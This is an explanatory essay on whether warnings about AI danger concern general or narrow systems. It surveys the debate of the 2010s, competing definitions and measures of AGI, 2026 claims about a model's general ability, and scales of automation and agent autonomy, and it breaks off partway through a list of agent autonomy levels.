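# Whether Warnings About AI Danger Concern General Intelligence or Narrow Systems

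## The claim that warnings about AI are really about strong AI

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity are often told that they must mean "strong" or general AI, a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities, which neither exists nor interests AI researchers. This reply took its familiar shape between 2014 and 2017. In September 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow if machines came to outthink people, and within months three others had voiced similar worries. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expected machines to take over many jobs without much trouble at first, and to become intelligent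 enough to worry about a few decades later. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who quotes all three in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), was one of several academics and journalists who answered them.

### The terms

Some of the disagreement in this exchange comes from the participants using half a dozen names for the machine they were arguing about.

Narrow AI is a system that is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not move the pieces on a physical board, as the Edinburgh researcher Alan Bundy points out in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). General-purpose AI is a system that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that translates, writes programs and explains tax forms, even if it does them all badly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds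 people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on what counts as "most" and on whether the system must also act on its own. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in almost every cognitive field. The definition requires this breadth because a pocket calculator already beats everyone at arithmetic, as the website AI Myths notes in *superintelligence is coming soon*.

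"Strong AI" has two meanings. Philosophers use it for a machine that really has a mind, while in public debate it usually means AGI. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking by an expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, mixes the two meanings. It argues that computers will never reproduce the human mind because they understand nothing, are not conscious, and lack the insight by which mathematicians see that a proof holds. Only the third reason concerns what a machine can do. A machine without understanding or consciousness could still outperform people at most tasks, which would be enough for AGI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who shared Bostrom's concern, said his worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

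Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step, is also separate from breadth. A thermostat, for example, runs largely on its own but does only one task.

### The replies

Within days of Gates's remark, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) dismissed it on the grounds that superintelligence was not "even a serious research priority". The magazine had asked Vicarious, a start-up Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI, what it was doing to guard against superintelligence, and concluded that it was doing nothing. That is weak evidence for the claim, because a company can try to build general AI and spend nothing on guarding against it. The article is more useful for the distinction that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, drew between intelligence and autonomy.

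A graduate researcher in AI made the case more carefully later that year, in Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*. The researcher granted that machine intelligence had a decent chance of eventually surpassing human intelligence, and that people would then need ways to contain it, but disputed the urgency. Musk had spoken of serious danger within five to ten years, and others thought the danger was further off but liable to arrive too suddenly for anyone to see it coming. The researcher argued that both warnings assume that progress so far amounts to a significant advance toward general AI, and that people are actively working on building it.

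The researcher drew on experience to dispute the idea that progress led toward general AI. A week's work had failed to stop a language system from making mistakes on sentences that contained the word "and". Systems of the time did one thing very well using shortcuts that were useless for anything else. A program that had learned to tell Jeeps from golf carts could not infer which would carry more cargo, and combining several such programs would not help, since none could use what another had learned. These systems also could not rewrite their own programming, as the runaway self-improvement scenario requires.

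The researcher rejected the other assumption, arguing that few people had an incentive to work on general AI while narrow AI was so profitable and still offered so much easy work. Only a fringe claimed to be building general AI. In the researcher's view, the job would take thousands of people decades, so a few start-up employees would not complete it by accident.

All of this describes AI in 2015. The researcher acknowledged that there might be a pressing need to prepare once the prerequisites for general AI became "a serious and fruitful line of research", so anyone who repeats the argument later has to check whether that has happened. The argument also had a gap from the start, because its evidence concerned finished programs, and a general method can produce a narrow program. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, gives the example of AlphaZero,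 the Go-playing system of the company DeepMind, whose learning algorithm reached champion level at chess within a day and then did the same at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

It is also doubtful that the warnings depended on the danger being near. Rob Bensinger's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AGI, cites a 2013 survey of leading AI researchers. Their median answers gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Bostrom thought these dates were too early, or at least that the researchers had left too little room for a late arrival. The objection from Motherboard applies to Musk's estimate of five to ten years but mostly not to Bostrom's book. The two camps nevertheless argued about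 timing more than anything else. Luke Muehlhauser's *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today* (2015) lists about twenty answers to critics, most of them labelled by topic. Seven are labelled "timelines" and one is labelled "narrow AI".

Both magazine articles rely on expert opinion, as did the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who polled his colleagues in 2016 and argued that the results refuted the surveys Bostrom had used. Allan Dafoe and Russell disputed this in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed and Dafoe was associated with, Dafoe and Russell faulted the poll's design and found its results similar to the earlier ones, and Etzioni then published a response and an apology. Some experts declined to guess when human-level AI would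 arrive. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes one who had heard John McCarthy, a founder of the field, say it was between five and five hundred years away.

In *AI Dangers*, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin (2017) criticised Bostrom's book and another by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. They objected that recent advances had come in specialised tasks such as image recognition, mostly where people had supplied large amounts of labelled data, and that faster chips do not by themselves make cleverer programs. They concluded that much of the case for existential risk rested on "mere logical possibility". A superintelligent machine is logically possible, but so are many other disasters. They thought nobody knew enough about superintelligence to estimate the risk and design a response, as scientists can for climate change or gene editing. The danger they took seriously was unemployment,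 and they cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden over the next few decades.

Häggström (2017) replied that this puts the burden of proof on one side only. He considered the hypothesis that superintelligence is within reach of human technology by 2100 and the hypothesis that it is not. On his reading, Dubhashi and Lappin would hold the second true until someone built a superintelligence. An opponent could equally hold the first true until someone demonstrated a barrier that no technology can overcome, and dismiss anything less as a mere logical possibility. Häggström defended neither stance and wanted the two hypotheses treated alike. When a critic compared the worry to fears of a black hole at the CERN particle collider, he answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the collider risk was small,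 and that nobody had done the same for AI.

He is right about the burden of proof, but that only leaves the question open and gives no reason to think superintelligence likely. Dubhashi and Lappin did offer evidence about the limits of the methods of their day. How far that evidence applies to later methods depends on whether those methods share the same limits, which is an empirical question.

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, Floridi mocked and rejected two "churches". Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent this or make the outcome benign. AItheists believe that computers only shuffle symbols, so real AI cannot exist and there is nothing to discuss. Floridi held that "true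 AI" is logically possible but "utterly implausible", since nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it. He argued that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit the machines, and that the serious risk is misuse by people, the "Humanity At Large" that H.A.L. stands for.

*Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016), a newspaper version of the argument, compared existing smart technology to climbing a tree, where reaching the top ends the journey and is not a step towards the moon. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a given method can lead to strong AI. Not knowing how to build something is also poor evidence of how far off it is. The Next Web (2016) published an ill-tempered reply that made similar objections, then relied on "the unrelenting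 logic of Moore's Law", the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Floridi had already answered this point, arguing that the law measures computing power, not intelligence.

### Three claims in one reply

A reader who comes away from these articles thinking that the warnings are "only about strong AI" has accepted three different claims at once.

1. The warnings refer to general AI.
2. Researchers do not pursue general or autonomous AI.
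3. Only general AI could do the harm that the warnings describe.

Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose Gates worries about superintelligence while several companies are hiring people to build AGI and a government has connected a crude missile detector directly to its launchers. His warning is about general AI, but researchers are trying to build it, and a narrow system could cause a catastrophe first.

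Suppose that every laboratory builds only single-purpose tools that act on request, and that a chemist warns about one of them, a program that only proposes poisonous molecules. No one is pursuing generality or autonomy in this case. The chemist's warning is about a narrow system, which would be enough to help someone with a laboratory commit murder.

A warning that a chess program will take over the world is mistaken if doing so requires general ability. AI could still be dangerous, because another laboratory may be working on general ability.

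The roboticist Rodney Brooks and Bensinger disagreed less than they seemed to about what the warnings referred to. Brooks thought the worriers had mistaken progress in one part of AI for progress toward a machine with a will of its own. Bensinger answered that the subject had been AGI all along, and that nobody feared "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots". Bostrom's defenders therefore already accept the critic's point that he means general AI.

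The dispute over what AI researchers were pursuing was awkward for the sceptics. Russell wrote, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that it was odd to defend AI by saying it would never succeed in its goals, as if cancer biologists were to announce that they had always known there would be no cure. Bundy expected no early success, but he traced the attempt at general AI back to McCarthy and the field's founding conference in 1956, and saw interest in it reviving. By December 2025 one line of criticism had reversed. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, who complains that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. O'Sullivan is as suspicious of the prophets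 as Floridi was, but he cannot also hold that nobody is trying to build superintelligence.

Several sceptics who seemed to be arguing that warnings about AI are really about strong AI accepted that weaker systems could also do the harm. Bundy's article, published in the same journal issue as Dubhashi and Lappin's, has a title that denies any threat to humanity. Yet in it he says that a dumb machine could threaten humanity if people let it release weapons of mass destruction by itself. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to intervene, and Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, but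 people were there to stop the response. The arms-control expert who ruled out strong AI agreed with Bundy, fearing that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a confrontation to catastrophe because they are stupid.

### Which systems to examine, and when

The three claims lead to different practical advice. If only general AI could do the harm and nobody is working on it, the sensible course is the one in Motherboard, which is to put a little effort into thinking about possible futures, follow the research, and act when general AI becomes a serious line of work. Existing products would only need to be checked for ordinary faults.

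If researchers are pursuing general AI, its risks need to be examined inside the laboratories, before the system works. Bensinger argued for starting early because a safe AGI may take longer to build than an unsafe one. He wrote that learning AGI is 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe version were 250 years away. On this reasoning, a distant date for AGI doesn't show that safety work can wait unless someone also estimates how long that work will take.

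If narrow systems can do the harm, an inspector should check what a machine controls, how fast it acts and whether a person can stop it, rather than how broad its abilities are. There was already reason to ask these questions in 1983. This work competes with inspecting AI laboratories only for money and attention. Floridi thought that competition serious enough to call talk of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", whereas Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* denied in 2017 that anyone had to choose. In practice, people did split into camps. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, new to the subject in 2022, thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were two names for one field, then learned that the two communities despised each other.

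## What separates a narrow system from a general one

A critic who says that a warning concerns only "strong" AI must be able to tell strong AI from other AI. The term has two meanings, so the critic could draw the line by whether a machine has a mind or by how wide a range of tasks it can do.

### Minds and abilities

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a view he rejected, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). Weak AI is the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds.

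Searle argued against the strong view with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rule book. Slips of paper with Chinese questions come in, and the person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes them back. People outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the person in the room understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

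Philosophers still disagree about this, but the danger is much the same whoever is right. If someone outside the room asks how to break into a bank's computers and gets a correct answer, the bank is at risk whether or not anyone understood the question. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue more generally in *Universal Intelligence* that a thorough enough performance test will detect any measurable difference understanding makes to what a machine can do, and that if it makes none, anyone who cares only about what the machine does can ignore it. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will.

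The early-warning system that reacted to a moonrise lacked understanding in the sense that affects performance, and a test could have shown this. A machine can work against somebody without having desires. Deep Blue had none in any sense Searle would have accepted, but it picked moves that led to winning positions, and Kasparov lost. Whether a machine has feelings matters a good deal for what people owe it, but that is a separate subject.

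How a machine works inside matters as evidence of how it will behave outside the test. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a program that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not mind this, so long as the program did well in a huge range of situations. That reply works for their measure, which covers every situation a computer could simulate, but real tests cover only a sample. A look-up table fails on the first question missing from it, whereas a system that works out its answers may not, and the two could have had identical scores until then. Engineers can study this difference in mechanism without deciding whether the machine has a mind.

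Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of the definition of AGI because nobody could apply a definition that required it. Scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious.

### The origin of "AGI"

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared, as far as Morris and colleagues know, in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and useful in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Morris and colleagues keep the part of this definition about what the machine can be used for and drop the part about its resemblance to a brain, since the neural networks behind chatbots have succeeded without learning the way people do.

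Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) among computer scientists in about 2001. They used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, without specifying which tasks or which people. A small group who thought the field had lost its ambition united around the term. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that these pioneers fully expected AGI to become superintelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told him.

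The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are really asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. That last use brings back Searle's idea of strong AI.

### How many tasks make a system general

A system can count as general-purpose AI without being AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks and does not specialise in one function or domain. This includes chatbots, image generators and even programs such as AlphaFold 3 that predict the structures of biological molecules. The report counts these biological programs because biologists can adapt them to other tasks. A model that learned to predict the shapes of proteins can also help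 predict which proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design short ring-shaped proteins.

Morris and colleagues, however, class the original AlphaFold as narrow because it only predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The two groups' classifications differ partly because the newer version handles more kinds of molecule, and partly because the groups count tasks differently. A biologist sees four separate tasks that an outsider would group together as work with molecules.

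Driving is also hard to classify as narrow or general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the definition from the International AI Safety Report and excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat driving as a bundle of tasks and rate a Waymo self-driving car as more general than a program that plays Go. Neither classification is wrong, because tasks do not come in natural units and any count of them depends on how finely someone divides the work.

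### A formula for breadth

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this problem by counting every task a computer could generate. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing.

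In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head on every toss, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. The rewards come from the environment, so the goal is part of it, and chess, a school exam or a day's work can all be environments.

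For each environment they take the total reward that the agent can expect and require that it never exceed 1. There are infinitely many environments, so the scores cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. They measure complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and every additional bit halves the weight. The agent's intelligence is the sum of its weighted scores:

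Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

In this formula π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity. The formula gives simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that does not know which environment it is in does well to try the simple possibilities first, and doing so raises its score on this measure.

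Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits, so that their weights in the sum are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Score in A (weight 1/2) | Score in B (weight 1/4) | Score in C (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins narrowly. If it were slightly less skilled and scored 0.5 everywhere, its sum would be 0.4375 and the specialist would win, even though only the generalist could do more than one thing. The total therefore mixes breadth with skill, and nobody can work out either from the total alone.

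The result also depends on the weights. A specialist that is perfect in C and useless elsewhere scores only 0.125. Deep Blue is roughly such a specialist, and chess gets a low weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has been rewarded after each observation, takes the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

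The length of the shortest program depends in turn on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If another reference machine needed three bits for environment B instead of two, the original generalist would drop to 0.45 and lose to the specialist. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change in this way, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided the reference machine is simple. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the choice of reference machine as far from trivial, and defines a wider family of measures that allows any non-negative weights. This family includes a measure that puts all the weight on chess, on which Deep Blue would score very highly.

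The formula cannot settle arguments about real systems for two further reasons. First, no program can compute the complexity term exactly, so Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave a practical test to later work. Second, the formula does not refer to human performance, whereas AGI is by definition a comparison with people. Legg and Hutter say they do not know how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as high.

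### Scales with people as the yardstick

Morris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, treat breadth and skill as separate axes of a grid. The table below gives some of their examples from September 2023.

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0: no AI | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Level 1, "emerging": like an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
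| Level 2, "competent": at least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Level 3, "expert": in the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| Level 4, "virtuoso": in the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Level 5, "superhuman": better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT in 2023 wrote short essays at the competent level but was at the emerging level on most other tasks, so it counted as "emerging AGI". "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what earlier writers meant by AGI. To count as general, a system must also be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs it. It does not need a body, and its autonomy is rated on a separate scale.

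Morris and colleagues did not provide a test with their grid, or specify which tasks count as "most" or what share of them a system must pass. They thought the share would be very high but probably not 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven and we still call people generally intelligent. This is in some tension with their remark that, to show a system is not AGI, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately.

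The grid also has only two columns for breadth, which is coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace them with five grades, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing:

- G.1 is mastery of a single task. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, belongs here.
- G.2 is mastery of a set of closely related tasks, such as several board games, or everything involved in driving for a Waymo car.
- G.3 covers several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get this grade.
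- G.4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5 covers all of them.

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same grade for breadth, although Claude could use a web browser and carry out much longer plans. A scale of breadth should leave those differences to other scales. The grade still depends partly on skill, because a domain counts only if the agent operates "successfully" in it, and someone has to decide what success means.

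*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards a measurement. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which maps the abilities psychologists found over about a century by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well. The paper turns the theory into ten domains worth ten percentage points each, tests AI systems on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people, and treats a score of 100% as AGI.

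| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each domain are more informative than the totals. GPT-4 scored above zero in six domains and GPT-5 in nine, so the later model was broader as well as more skilled. Both scored zero on storing new information from experience. A system with full marks in every other domain would score 90% but could not remember what its employer had told it the day before, which would rule it out of most jobs. The totals also depend on the choice to weight the domains equally. Dropping memory storage from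 the list would raise GPT-5's total to 63%.

A more basic worry about borrowing tests from psychology is that they rely on human abilities tending to go together. This lets a short test stand in for a wide skill in people, but it may not do so in machines. Morris and colleagues warned that researchers must check whether such tests suit computers before relying on them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their grid, says that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

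### Four systems

Every scheme above puts a pocket calculator at the narrow end, however good it is at arithmetic, because it can do nothing else.

Chess engines are nearly as easy to classify. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. AlphaZero is a slightly harder case because its learning algorithm mastered three board games, but Morris and colleagues still classify it as narrow. On the five-grade scale, it would fit G.2, whose standard example is mastery of board games.

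A language model trained only to predict text is harder to classify as narrow or general. It has a single training objective, and by that standard it is as specialised as Deep Blue. But text covers almost every subject. To predict the last line of a worked sum, it helps to be able to do the sum, and to predict a reply in French, it helps to know French. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this makes language special, because a machine that has mastered it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. In people, other abilities depend less on language, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave them able to do mathematics and play chess.

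In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig concluded that the language models of the day were already AGI, since they could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but argued that it matters little without performance. In their view, a model that can write code and do sums, but not reliably, is not yet general enough. The AI researcher Joscha Bach objected on grounds of learning efficiency, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. A narrow training objective does not imply a narrow system, whether or not these language models count as AGI, and the critics of the 2010s, who looked at what each program had been built to do, would have misjudged them.

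The fourth case is a model that can do research mathematics but gets easy questions about pictures wrong. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model and 17 others on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

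Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked each model every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. They then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, and Astra got 83.4% overall and 73.9% on families that tested vision. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

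These failures are real but easy to exaggerate. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Human volunteers who answered one question from each family were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models do better than a typical person on a single try. When a model failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four variants, which looks more like unreliability than a missing ability.

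People and models differ most in which questions they get wrong. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues first collected, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, and the models had the opposite order. More thinking time does not fix this. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high added 42 points on mathematical questions and three on visual ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, reports a similar pattern in 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models. Perception accounts for 53% of the failures and abstract reasoning for 5%. Most of the rest involve facts that a viewer has to infer from the picture.

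Bengio and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". It does not make Astra a narrow system. The rating on the Levels of AGI grid depends on most tasks, so miscounting mugs would hardly affect it. The miscounting would matter more under the standard that a machine is disqualified if there is even one task that people can do and it cannot. The question would then be whether 96.8% is "adequate".

### The claims of September 2026

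OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He was more cautious in remarks reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, saying that in a couple of years people might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Independent researchers and benchmark makers told Live Science that Astra's record scores owed more to heavily optimised prompts than to general intelligence.

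AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted that neither man had given a definition or a test. It then compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, none of which the whole field accepts. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, to the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also included ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

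The most direct evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the organisers use for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its own reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. The organisers had said that even a perfect result would not prove a system to be AGI. The gap between the two scores also raises the question of whether the test is of the model alone or of the model together with the software around it, which most definitions don't address.

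A similar question arises about a proof that OpenAI published within days of these statements. The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done together. A company might own systems that together cover most human abilities before any single system does.

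*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that more evidence about capabilities will not end disputes over whether AI systems are AGI, because the definitions measure different things. The paper checks the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against the main families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The capability grid of Morris and colleagues, the psychological battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, and tests of how efficiently a machine learns did not. Definitions based on economic work gave no verdict because evidence that machines were replacing workers was lacking.

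One author did all the scoring, and some of the evidence is dated. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of an earlier set of ARC puzzles, so Astra's result on the newer set weakens the verdict based on learning efficiency in particular. The central point still holds, because a system can improve at every task in one definition without getting closer to meeting the requirement in another. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, but readers can infer little about AGI from that score without knowing how well people do on the same test and how much computer use should count.

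Astra is general-purpose AI by any definition. Whether it is AGI depends on which tasks count, how reliably it must do them, and whether it has to learn on the job. Anyone who says that AGI has arrived, or who answers a warning by saying that it concerns AGI and that AGI does not exist, now has to say which definition they are using.

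## What it means for a machine to make the final decision

People who dismiss a warning as being about "strong AI" often picture a machine that can do many things and also acts on its own. But whether a system meets a definition of AGI does not determine how much it does on its own, because engineers can make a very capable system wait for permission and let a very simple one act without it. It is easier to judge how much a system does on its own by looking at one action at a time.

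The final decision about an action is the last choice before it takes effect, after which nobody has a real chance to stop it. If a bank's software marks a payment as suspicious and a clerk blocks it, the clerk has made the final decision. If the software blocks the payment itself and the customer finds out at the till, the software has made the final decision. If the software sends a payment that the clerk can recall until midnight, the clerk makes the final decision, provided someone tells them in time.

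### Ten levels of automation

A much-cited scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were close to the depths their bodies could stand, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do their work unaided, so the useful designs lay between these two extremes. According to a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

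The table below follows the condensed version of the scale in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014). The right-hand column, which is not part of the scale, shows what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
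| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
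| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

Cummings describes the scale as mainly about who has authority to make the final decision. That authority can pass to the machine between levels 5 and 6. If the person is asleep or on the phone, the action is held up at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even if the machine and its proposal are identical.

A person at level 6 still makes the final decision if there is enough time to notice the proposal, understand it and object. Some actions have to happen too fast for that. Cummings puts the lag in human nerves and muscles at about half a second, in which a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres. From level 7 upward, the action begins before anyone is told about it, so a person can stop it only if it is slow or happens in stages. An experimental arm at Sheridan's laboratory could unscrew a nut by following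 a recorded list of commands, and the operator could take over partway through by pulling on the control stick. A driver has no time to stop an airbag from inflating.

Rating a whole system with a single number can mislead. When US Airways flight 1549 lost engine power in 2009, the captain made the final decision to land on the Hudson River, but the flight computer made many small decisions to trim the plane and hold it at the right speed for gliding, which pilots find difficult. To handle such cases, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues applied the ten levels separately to perceiving, thinking and acting. Their approach can describe a radar system that leaves the decision to fire entirely to an officer but decides by itself which objects appear on the officer's screen.

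### Agents and their users

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a single job, and its user may want to approve only some of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore grades agents by the part the user plays. Its example is a single agent, with the same model and tools throughout, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

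- L1, the user as operator: the user runs the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- L2, collaborator: the two share the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- L4, approver: the agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires approval.
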